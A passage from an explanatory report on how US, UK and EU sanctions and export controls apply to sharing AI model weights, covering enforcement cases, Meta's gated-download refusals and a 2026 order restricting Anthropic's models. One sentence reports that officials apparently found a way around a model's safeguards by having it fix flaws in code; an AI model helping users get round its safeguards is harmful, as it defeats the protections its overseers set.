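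A third case, against Exodus, is especially relevant to companies that give software away and rely on their terms of use. Exodus offered a free program for managing cryptocurrency, and users had to accept terms that prohibited exports to embargoed countries and to people on the SDN list. For much of the period, however, Exodus had no practical way to enforce those terms. OFAC (2025) counted 254 times that staff helped users who said they were in Iran. In 12 of these cases, staff recommended a VPN to get around another company's block, although they knew that US law was the reason for the block. Exodus agreed to pay $3,103,360, including $630,000 that it could invest in compliance.

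The terms of use did not protect Exodus. OFAC cited them as evidence that the company knew about the prohibition. Hugging Face's terms also require users to obey sanctions law, but they might protect Hugging Face just as little if it knew that particular users were violating them.

OFAC based the violations on customer support, not on the downloads. It may have thought the free program was exempt or otherwise permitted, though it did not say so. Or it may have had better evidence about support, because the Iranian users had identified themselves in their messages.

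OFAC's calculation of the Exodus penalty gives a rough idea of what free downloads might cost a developer. OFAC started from $1,000 for each of the 242 ordinary violations and $377,700 for each of the 12 it considered egregious. At those rates, the starting point for 500 free downloads from Iran would be $500,000 if OFAC treated them all as ordinary violations, or about $189 million if it considered them all egregious. What the developer knew could therefore greatly affect the penalty, even though OFAC can penalise a company that knew nothing.

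Automatic approval is risky for a developer that asks applicants for their country. If an applicant selects Iran and immediately receives the files, the form is written evidence that the developer had reason to know it was supplying someone in Iran. Collecting this information and ignoring it may be legally worse than never asking, although OFAC has also criticised companies for failing to collect location data.

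### GitHub's licence for Iran

GitHub instead asked OFAC for permission. Its licence for Iran covers private and paid services as well as free public ones, so an Iranian university can set up an account for its students. Paying may still be difficult because GitHub relies on outside payment processors that may block payments from Iran.

GitHub's services vary considerably among the embargoed territories:

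| Territory | Public repositories | Private and paid services |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Available under the OFAC licence | Available under the OFAC licence |
| Cuba | Generally available | Generally available |
| Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Free access for personal communications, not commercial use | Restricted |
| North Korea | Unavailable | Unavailable |

Even with the licence, GitHub may still restrict people on the SDN list, other blocked parties and certain government officials, wherever they are, and nobody may use the site on their behalf. If GitHub decides that an Iranian user belongs to one of these groups, it disables all the account's features. The user can appeal by sending information that shows GitHub made a mistake. An American company can therefore refuse listed parties without rejecting everyone who lives in an embargoed country.

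OFAC issued this licence to GitHub alone, so other companies cannot rely on it. Hugging Face would need its own unless an exemption or general licence already covered its service. GitHub's decision to seek a licence is weak evidence that free public files need one, because the licence covers private repositories and paid subscriptions, which are much harder to describe as publishing. In Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, where GitHub has no licence, it still offers free public repositories on the basis that they support personal communications.

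### British and European sanctions

A British developer faces narrower country restrictions. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the closest British counterpart to OFAC, has no sanctions that prohibit most activity with an entire country, according to OFAC's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026). Its financial sanctions apply mainly to named people and organisations, so they would not require a developer to refuse Leila just because she lives in Tehran. Other British rules restrict particular kinds of trade.

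Britain also counts ownership differently. Its sanctions extend to an organisation if one listed person owns more than half of it, and OFSI does not normally add together the stakes of several listed owners. The laboratory with blocked shareholders of 30% and 20% would therefore generally be free of British sanctions. The sanctions also cover organisations that a listed person controls without owning a majority, for instance through the right to appoint most of the board. For breaches since 15 June 2022, OFSI, like OFAC, can penalise a company that did not know it was breaking the rules.

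British sanctions prohibit making "economic resources" available to listed people and companies. The term covers assets other than money that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. A file that everyone can download for free has almost no resale value, which is a good argument that it is not an economic resource. But the argument might fail, because a listed company could use the weights to run a paid service.

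The European Union also combines asset freezes on listed parties with restrictions on particular goods, technology and services. Its asset-freeze regulations normally excuse people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules, which is more forgiving than American or British civil liability. Both the EU and the UK exclude software "in the public domain" from their export controls on products with both civilian and military uses, similar to the American exclusion for published software. This does not create a general exception to an asset freeze.

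These differences matter less if a European developer publishes weights through an American platform. Transactions that pass through the United States must comply with US sanctions, and the platform must follow American rules wherever the developer is based. A model from London or Paris can therefore be unavailable in Tehran because its host is American.

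## Do US export controls cover weights that anyone can download?

US export controls generally do not cover model weights that anyone can download and share. BIS leaves published software and technology outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A developer who posts weights openly therefore needs no licence from BIS, even if people download them in China or Iran, but must still consider OFAC's sanctions separately. The position is less clear when a developer lets most of the world download a model but refuses a few countries.

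### What counts as published

Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, conferences open to the interested public, and websites available to the public.

A developer who puts weights on an open Hugging Face page, under a licence that lets anyone copy them, closely fits the last example. The exclusion takes those weights out of the EAR altogether, regardless of where the recipient lives or whether the recipient is on the Entity List. A Chinese laboratory on that list can download them without anyone having to apply for an export licence.

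The exclusion covers both software and technology, so a developer who publishes weights doesn't need to know which they are. The distinction matters more before publication, because sharing unpublished technology with a foreigner inside the United States can be a deemed export, but sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. If so, an American laboratory that shows unreleased weights to an Iranian engineer on a US visa may be exporting them to Iran. Once the laboratory publishes the weights, the engineer can download them like anyone else.

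BIS makes two exceptions to the exclusion. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets extra requirements for public availability. Files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, also stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly.

Neither exception normally affects model weights. A language model may be able to write encryption code or help design a gun part, but its weights are not an encryption program or a printable file. But the firearms exception shows that BIS can remove a particular kind of file from the exclusion even though people can post it freely online.

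### The 2025 control on unpublished weights

BIS briefly had a control specifically for model weights, but it did not cover open ones. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created control number 4E091 for models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations). The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data.

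Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS said it would normally refuse applications for most destinations. It made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they met certain security conditions. The control also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It planned to refuse most license applications because even one leak could be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep all of the model's capabilities, and anyone could copy the files again.

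That argument applies at least as strongly to weights that a developer releases to everyone. BIS nevertheless exempted all published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of openness outweighed the risks. For instance, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation applications.

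The exemption for published weights had no upper limit, so a developer with a model far above the threshold could have posted the weights publicly without a licence, but would have needed one to send them to a single company in Brazil. BIS accepted this because it did not expect the most powerful models to be open, and it said the government would keep watching for greater risks.

The threshold for closed models could also rise. BIS's control began at 10²⁶ training operations or the number a developer would need to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks, whichever was higher. Developers could use official guidance to determine whether a model was covered, or ask BIS to decide.

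BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. The definition of "published" also covers foreign models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the control on American closed models by releasing a stronger open one.

A separate test dealt with derivative models. A company could train published weights further, keep the result private and still send it abroad without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of *P*, whichever was higher. Some invented values of *P* show how the two limits would have moved:

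| Operations needed to match the best published model (*P*) | Control on closed models begins at | Extra training allowed on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Suppose *P* is 10²⁶ and a company starts from published weights that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If it adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the private derivative remains exempt even though its total training compute is above the threshold. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence to export the derivative unless it publishes that model too. Ordinary fine-tuning by a university or a small company would have been far below the limit.

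No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. BIS had required exporters to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. 4E091 still stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

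The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. The new rule mainly covers chips and foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed, and notes that BIS kept two parts of the old rule, both on advanced computing hardware.

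The repeal changed little for open-weight developers, since 4E091 had never covered published weights and § 734.7 predates the control. Unpublished weights no longer have their own control number, but exporting them can still require a licence.

### Does refusing some countries undo the exclusion?

A developer who refuses applicants from certain countries may weaken the claim that its weights are published. Weights count as published only if they are available to the public and the people who obtain them are free to pass them on. A request form limits who gets the files, and a licence can limit sharing afterwards.

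One argument for treating a gated model as published is that the rule refers only to restrictions on "further dissemination", and an access form doesn't restrict sharing by someone who already has the weights. An approved user in Paris can post them on an open page if the licence permits it. Another argument is that "the public" need not mean every person on earth. A magazine sold only in the United States has still been published, in the ordinary sense of the word.

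BIS's examples, however, suggest that a release isn't public if people in some countries are barred from it. A subscription qualifies if it is available "without restriction to any individual" who wants it, and public dissemination means "unlimited distribution". A download form that blocks everyone in Iran fits neither phrase. The list isn't exhaustive, so a release can qualify without matching an example, but the examples are good evidence of what BIS means by "public".

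Whether the licence allows redistribution is therefore important:

| How the developer releases the weights | Are they published? |
|---|---|
| Open page, and anyone may share copies | Yes |
| Form that approves everyone, and anyone may share copies | Very probably |
| Form that refuses some countries, but approved users may share copies with anyone | Arguable |
| Open page, but the licence forbids sharing copies | Doubtful |
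| Form that refuses some countries, and the licence forbids sharing copies | Probably not |

These are readings of the regulation, not rulings by BIS. The third case matters most for developers of gated models, and § 734.7 does not settle it.

Many licences allow redistribution on conditions. A requirement to keep a copyright notice is unlikely to matter, because it affects how people share the weights but not whether they can. A clause about export law is harder to assess. If it only requires users to obey applicable export controls, it may restrict nothing, because none apply to published weights. A clause that bars particular countries or people whatever the law requires does restrict sharing. Meta's SAM licence comes close to this, since it requires that a user not be a target of trade controls. A territorial clause raises the same problem.

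If the weights lost their published status, they would return to the ordinary export-control system. Most exports under that system need no licence, so some foreign downloads would still be legal. But posting the files would then count as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long regarded making software available for download outside the United States as exporting it. The developer would have to keep the files from embargoed countries and some organisations on the Entity List, and consider foreign users inside the United States.

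A developer with a strict and accurate form would lose little without the exclusion, because it already refuses most of the people for whom it would need a licence. A developer is worst off if its form is strict enough to cast doubt on the exclusion but too weak to stop an applicant in Tehran, because it has then given up its best defence without preventing the export. A form can weaken a developer's position under sanctions law in the same way.

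If a model's licence allows redistribution and someone else posts the weights on an open page, the weights are arguably published, even if the developer's own page still has a form. The test in section 734.7 is whether software "has been made available to the public", regardless of who made it available, and anyone can obtain the copy without restriction. This argument is weaker if the licence forbade the copy. A cautious company could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the answer might be unfavourable.

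### The rules for screening encryption downloads

US regulations already describe a screened download page for encryption software, though not for model weights. BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* covers certain encryption programs that remain under the EAR. Making one available online to people outside the United States counts as exporting it, unless the provider takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

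For one group of encryption products, BIS describes precautions of three kinds:

- The provider checks the address of every computer requesting the software from outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It verifies that the address does not belong to a foreign government, for instance because it ends in ".mil" or ".gouv".
- The provider tells everyone who requests the software that it is subject to export controls and that they cannot export it without a licence or other authorisation.
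- Everyone who requests it must confirm that they understand this and that the software is not intended for a government user. Ticking a box can be enough if it is as binding as a written statement.

A program or a person can do the checking. The provider does not have to collect names, dates of birth or identity documents, and BIS does not tell it to investigate whether people are truthful. If an official at a foreign ministry downloaded the software from a home connection and falsely ticked the box, the provider would still have followed all the steps that BIS lists.

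A developer of open-weight models could build a similar page cheaply. It would check whether an applicant's network address is in an embargoed territory, rather than whether it belongs to a government domain, and ask applicants to confirm where they live and that they are not on a sanctions list. Meta's forms ask for more than this. But following § 734.17 would not protect the developer, because BIS wrote it for encryption and it does not bind OFAC.

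The section also bears on whether a gated model can count as published. BIS lets encryption providers either make their source code publicly available and meet some further requirements, which takes the software out of the EAR, or keep the software under the EAR and screen the people who download it. BIS asks for screening only in the second case, which is modest evidence that it associates screening with software that is not public. This does not prove that adding a form makes public software private, since a provider could screen downloads voluntarily.

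### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department has used export controls against two models that nobody could download. Anthropic, an American AI company, offered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only through servers it controlled. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to them without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

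The order covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same.

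Anthropic shut both models down for all customers that day because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Network addresses would not have helped much. Under the order, an American living in Berlin could keep using the models but a German visiting Boston could not, and their addresses would have suggested the opposite. To enforce a rule based on nationality, a company would need to check passports or other documents.

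The order went much further than 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time. When BIS introduced that control in 2025, it placed no new restrictions on using models through an app or API, and it exempted foreign employees of American companies from the licence requirement for weights. According to Harvard Law Review, the order was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091. The order instead cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

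Members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department's action within a week. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked which laws the department was relying on, and whether it had completed the required consultation and public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. Bloomberg called the action an unprecedented use of export-control law in *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

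The main legal difficulty was that nothing obviously left the country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models typically stay on American servers while people abroad use the models. Wiley says BIS had historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it or receive its code.

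Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. A Harvard Law Review piece finds this unconvincing because people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export.

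The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on § 734.7, because so many people used the models. That defence looks weak, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but had never released its weights, so users had no copy to pass on.

Sending downloadable weights abroad is plainly a transmission out of the United States, but export controls exclude them because they are published. Export-control law therefore applies most clearly to a developer that privately sends unpublished weights to somebody abroad.

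On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence after deciding that the company had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the limits on both models. The limits had lasted 18 days. Another company had meanwhile sued the government, arguing among other things that the models were informational materials.

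Open-weight developers used the episode to advertise. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the order, and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could download and run themselves. The order may have prompted that sales pitch, but Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight. The model still had a real appeal to customers, because no government could have switched it off for a company that had already downloaded it.

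Commerce might try to send a similar notice to the developer of an open-weight model. It would probably have to do so before the release, while the weights were still unpublished and subject to the EAR. The developer could then argue that posting the weights for everyone is publication and needs no licence, and free-speech principles give that argument some support. After the release, Commerce could use a notice to make the developer take down its own page, but it could not recall copies that others already had.

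## Which countries are refused in practice, and does the law explain it?

Meta has not published a list of countries whose residents it refuses, so most of what outsiders know comes from people it has rejected. Users in China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Iran report refusals, but so do users in the United States and France. Sanctions law largely explains the refusals in Iran. No US embargo would require Meta to refuse everyone in China or Russia, and the complaints don't prove that Meta refuses everyone there.

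### Stated policies and users' reports

Meta describes Llama as "broadly available" and does not name any countries it refuses, although its licences withhold some multimodal models (which process images as well as text) from the EU. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) grants rights worldwide, except to targets of trade controls. Hugging Face tells users to obey sanctions law but does not list the countries affected. GitHub lists them and says it tries not to restrict anyone more than the law requires.

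Several other developers have released weights without reviewing applicants. OpenAI put its gpt-oss models on an open page in 2025, and NVIDIA has done the same with many of its Nemotron models. Google required users to log in and accept a licence for Gemma 3, then granted access immediately. A platform could still block someone's connection before they reached any of these pages.

| Release or platform | Stated policy | What users report |
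|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | No list of refused countries; some multimodal models withheld from the EU | Refusals in China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Israel, France, the Czech Republic and the United States |
| Meta's SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 | Rights worldwide, except for targets of trade controls | Refusals in China |
| Meta's LLM Compiler | Approval required | Refusals of a user in Portugal and one with a US university email address |
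| Hugging Face | Users must obey US and other applicable law | A suspected block in Pakistan, probably a rate limit |
| GitHub | No service in North Korea; limited service in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Blocking in Iran, contrary to GitHub's policy |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Immediate access after accepting a licence | No review to fail |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, many NVIDIA Nemotron models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Open download | No review to fail |

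### Complaints about Llama

Most of the Llama complaints are short posts on Hugging Face. In ddonetskov's thread *Access Request*, one user from Kazakhstan reported a rejection, and another wrote that Meta did not distribute Llama 3.1 to citizens of China and Russia. Someone in ERmak1581's thread *Your request to access this repo has been rejected* claimed that Meta always rejected applicants from Russia and Israel. In HLearning's thread *中国区的账号, 都会被拒绝?* ("Do all accounts from China get rejected?"), several people replied that they had been rejected too.

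These posts are less independent than they look. The sentence about Chinese and Russian citizens appears word for word in JasonLee996's *Reject without reason?*, so one person may have posted it in both threads. A different user in that thread complained in Russian about a refusal, but may live outside Russia, for example in Kazakhstan, Israel or Germany. The claim about citizenship is also doubtful, because Meta asks for a country on its forms, not a nationality.

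The best evidence that the declared country matters comes from applicants who thought of changing it. In *Banned for Iranian People*, a user complained that answering honestly had wasted an hour when choosing another country would have been easy, and later reported registering again with a different account and country. Someone in HLearning's thread advised Chinese applicants to delete their requests and pick another country. But nobody in these threads tested this properly by submitting two applications that were identical except for the country.

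Only one person connected with Meta offered an explanation. In M-A-T-T's *Access Requirements*, a thread about LLM Compiler, a user asked what applicants had to do to get access. A commenter whose Hugging Face profile gives the name Hugh Leather replied that the requirements were probably "due to sanctions screening" and that the user might have signed up from a restricted country. Meta's *Chris Cummins* page lists Leather as a co-author of the research behind the model, so this was an informed guess. Someone replied that they had used an American university email address. Another participant had typed "random things" into the form and got access, which suggests that Meta's checks were weak at the time or that the random answers happened not to trigger them.

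### Applicants in China and the SAM 3 models

Chinese users have written much more detailed complaints about Meta's image models SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. In July and August 2026, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, and hallowheart, the researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology, asked Meta to reconsider its refusals. liangzi001 wrote in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access* that they were building a tool for making 3D characters and props, and had added a public project page so that Meta could verify this.

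Other applicants in China described similarly ordinary work:

- stone0218, in *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, worked for a media company in Chongqing and wanted to track characters and props in short dramas.
- CUDDLIU, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, worked for a Shanghai robotics company and wanted robots to recognise stairs, floors and obstacles.
- 3Shan, in *Request for reconsideration of SAM 3 model access*, was a researcher at Jilin University who wanted to piece together fragments of ancient bamboo slips.
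- Cymbidiumssp, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, gave Wuhan University as an affiliation and planned to find waste dumps in aerial and satellite images.
- Issea-Occupia, in *Request for Reconsideration / Reset of Rejected SAM 3.1 Access*, was an undergraduate at Xidian University working on 3D scenes.
- clusternlh, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, was affiliated with the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and a robotics company, and wanted to evaluate videos of robot arms for a competition.

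Meta also refused a student at the University of Science and Technology of China who wanted VGGT-Omega, a model for reconstructing 3D scenes. In *Request for Reconsideration of VGGT-Omega Access for Academic Research*, the student, Pearl-Ding, described the rejection as automatic and promised to follow the model's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0. This standard Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use has no condition about sanctions or the user's country. The access form therefore excluded someone whom the licence would have allowed to use the model.

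These accounts are good evidence that Meta has refused a variety of people in China, including some with no obvious military connection. They don't show that it refuses everyone there, because approved applicants have no reason to write public appeals.

### Refusals that look like mistakes

Some rejections are hard to explain by any country rule. In *Access request rejected for meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, hugepofs, a hobbyist in northwest Arkansas, was refused access to Llama 2 for small personal projects. In ddonetskov's thread, a student researcher physically in the United States, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also reported a refusal. In *Why rejected?*, awebb, an American developer, was refused even though Meta had approved all their other repository requests. A country rule could hardly explain that case unless something in the developer's application had changed.

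Meta has also apparently rejected and approved the same person on different sites. nimhar reported this in *Access was rejected, in official llama website access was granted*. An expert witness from the Czech Republic replied with the same complaint and asked why they were good enough for the police and the courts but not for Facebook. The witness also posted a command for converting a one-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta's site into Hugging Face's format. Another user reported the same conflict in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*. Either one of the decisions was wrong, or Meta applied different criteria on the two sites.

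Meta's exclusion of the EU from its multimodal models may explain why French applicants were refused some Llama models but not others. FalconNet, in *France => Access request rejected*, had access to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3.2, which fits the exclusion. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a student in France who needed the models for paid courses reported refusals for every version of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, which the exclusion did not cover. The student reported a rejection in under 30 seconds, too fast for a person to have considered the application properly, and switched to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to continue the course.

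Mistakes on the form could explain some of these cases. zrcml123, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, did not remember knowingly submitting a full application and suspected that required details were missing. VSVedeneev, in *Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*, wondered if the project description had been unclear. Neither gave a country. liangzi001 gave only a surname as a full name when appealing. If the original application did the same, a program could have rejected it as incomplete or been unable to distinguish the applicant from listed people with that surname.

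### What complaints cannot show

Complaints don't show how many people Meta refuses or what share of applicants it refuses from each country. Hugging Face recorded 79,176 downloads of SAM 3.1 in one month. One program can fetch the same files many times, so this isn't a count of people, but it suggests that the public appeals could be a tiny share of applications.

Complaints can also make one country look far worse treated than it is. Suppose Meta receives 10,000 applications, 4,000 of them from China, and rejects 5% from every country. It would refuse 200 people in China and 300 elsewhere. If one in 20 of those refused in China posted an appeal, but only one in 60 of those refused elsewhere, ten of the 15 complaints would come from China even though the rejection rate was the same everywhere. These numbers are invented, but Chinese users may well appeal more often if they have seen others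 do it, and many of the SAM appeals have almost identical titles.

The appeals also do not establish why Meta rejected anyone. Several applicants promise not to use SAM for surveillance, weapons or military purposes. These promises reflect what they think Meta is worried about, or what an earlier appeal mentioned, but Meta has not confirmed that it rejected people on those grounds.

If the complaints are true, Meta isn't just blocking applicants from embargoed countries, because that would let in an applicant in Shanghai who gave China as their country. It also can't just be blocking a longer list of countries, unless that list includes the United States.

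### Comparing the refusals with the law

The Harbin Institute of Technology has been on the US Entity List since 5 June 2020. The US government added it because the institute had "sought to use U.S. technology for Chinese missile programs" (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). Exporters need a licence to send it anything subject to US export-control rules, even ordinary items, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

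That listing gives Meta a good reason to be careful about hallowheart, but it may not legally require a refusal. The Entity List doesn't apply if SAM 3 counts as published, which is debatable because Meta reviews applicants but lets approved users share copies.

Meta's licence goes further. It defines trade controls to include export controls and sanctions imposed by the United States, the United Nations, the EU or the UK, and excludes anyone these controls target. Meta could therefore treat the institute as excluded even if BIS would allow the download. It could also exclude a company that only the EU had sanctioned. Meta's *DINOv3 License*, for another family of image models, begins its definition of sanctions the same way, so Meta seems to reuse this language.

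Many other Chinese universities are on the Entity List, under different conditions. The University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities* guide, for staff checking foreign partners, includes Beihang University, Sichuan University and the Beijing Institute of Technology. BIS presumes it will deny applications to export to the Beijing Institute of Technology, but reviews those for Sichuan University case by case. The Commerce Department added USTC to the list in 2024, which could explain why the two USTC applicants were refused.

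A screening program might also match an applicant to the wrong institution. In *Request for manual review/reset of rejected SAM 3 access*, chchnii gave an employer's full name as "University of Science and Technology", words that appear in the names of several universities.

For the other applicants, the law explains much less:

| Refused applicant | Possible legal reason | How well it explains the refusal |
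|---|---|---|
| User in Iran | US embargo | Well, unless an exemption or general licence covers the weights |
| Researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology | Entity List | Well only if the weights are subject to export controls |
| Independent developer in China | None apparent | Poorly |
| Users in Russia | Restrictions on particular people, goods and services | Partly |
| User from Kazakhstan | None apparent | Poorly |
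| French applicant for Llama 3.2 | None; Meta's licence excludes the EU | The licence explains it, but sanctions do not |
| Applicants in Arkansas and Wisconsin | None apparent | Poorly |

Russia is harder to classify than China. GitHub does not count Russia among the territories under US sanctions, but it does not allow exports to Russia or Belarus of its self-hosted Enterprise Server or its Copilot coding assistant, both commercial products subject to export controls. It does not name China in any of these lists. An American company that treated its weights as controlled software could reasonably be stricter about Russia than about most countries. That reason for strictness no longer applies if the weights are published, although the company would still have to avoid dealing with sanctioned Russians.

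### Why refuse more people than the law requires?

Over-compliance means refusing people or transactions that sanctions and export controls permit. It differs from a false refusal, which a company makes by mistake. Meta's rejection of an ordinary Chinese developer is over-compliance if Meta has decided to exclude China, but a false refusal if it intends to exclude only listed parties. Meta gives no reason for the rejection, so the developer cannot tell which it is.

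Makers of other software often restrict Iranians more than the law requires. Jafarbeklou reports that Autodesk, which makes design and engineering programs, blocks access from places under US sanctions, including Iran, where students get error messages or dropped connections. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, describes a similar restriction on Adobe Express, a design tool. These cases show that refusing a whole country is common practice, but Iran, unlike China, is under an embargo.

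Concern about parties on US lists is the most plausible reason for treating China more strictly than, say, Brazil. Hundreds of Chinese organisations are on these lists, and it is hard to tell from a form whether an applicant works with one of them. But this concern would justify checking affiliations carefully, which Meta's form already makes possible. It does not explain why a media company in Chongqing would fail the check, unless the program mistakenly matched it with another company.

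Concern about military use could also explain why Meta seems strict with SAM. An army could use SAM to find vehicles in drone footage, and Meta's licence prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses. This explanation is less convincing for the Arkansas hobbyist, and a promise on a form is poor evidence that someone will stay away from military work.

Politics may also matter, as some refused users believe, though political hostility would be an odd reason to refuse Israelis. American companies refuse to serve China with many of their hosted models. A reply in *Only three models showing in the Model List*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, attributes missing models to the regional policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mentions many affected users in China. But OpenAI released gpt-oss on an open page, so a company's policy on hosted models does not predict its policy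 on weights.

The US government's export control order against Anthropic in June 2026 could have made other companies more cautious, but it cannot have been the original reason for their caution, because Meta's SAM licence already excluded targets of trade controls in November 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

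The cost of review probably explains more than any of these. Meta earns nothing directly from a free download, and approving the wrong person could bring a penalty. Wrongly refusing someone does Meta little harm, since that person can't easily appeal and will probably use another model. A company in this position has good reason to set an automatic screen strictly and leave mistakes uncorrected. This would account for both the cautious treatment of Chinese applicants and the strange refusals in Arkansas and France.

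GitHub's appeal process shows that a company can choose differently. But GitHub has more to gain from getting the decisions right, because it has paying customers in many of these countries.

### When the user's own government blocks the site

Some people cannot download weights because their own government has blocked the platform. In October 2023, Hugging Face acknowledged "regrettable accessibility issues in China" (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*). A spokesperson said the company wished Chinese users had better access but could do little about government regulations.

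A Beijing engineer using the name Johnson7788 had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, according to ChinaTalk. After contacting Hugging Face and running network tests, the engineer decided on 19 September that the Cyberspace Administration of China was responsible. The engineer updated an answer on the question-and-answer site Zhihu almost daily until 8 October. It received 1,000 upvotes before it too was blocked in mid-October.

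What the user sees gives some indication of who is responsible:

| What the user sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A notice that the repository's authors rejected the request | The developer's decision |
| Error 403 before the model page opens | Usually the platform, though a filter on the user's network can produce it too |
| Error 429 | Too many requests from one account or network address |
| A connection that drops or never opens | A government block, a company's block or an ordinary fault |

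In *Hugging Face Website Access Issue in Pakistan*, a student suspected a regional block because the site worked only through a VPN. The error was 429, which means too many requests. If the student shared a public IP address with other customers, those customers' downloads could have used up the allowance. A VPN changes the address, so it would fix this problem as well as get around a country block.

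The Chinese block may have contributed to Meta's refusals. If it was still in place in 2026, many of the SAM applicants in China must have used a VPN to reach Hugging Face. Their connections would have appeared to come from Japan or the United States, although they had entered China on their forms. A program that rejected every such mismatch would have refused them even if Meta had no rule against China.

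## Why do some licences exclude the EU, the UK, South Korea or the United States?

Some developers offer models free to most of the world but include a territorial clause in the licence that gives people in the EU, the UK, South Korea or the United States no right to use them. No embargo covers these places. The developers' motives seem mostly legal. They may want to avoid duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, or to limit copyright claims. MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, has publicly explained its clause. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, gives no reason in its licences, and Meta has given only a general one.

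### Tencent's and MiniMax's clauses

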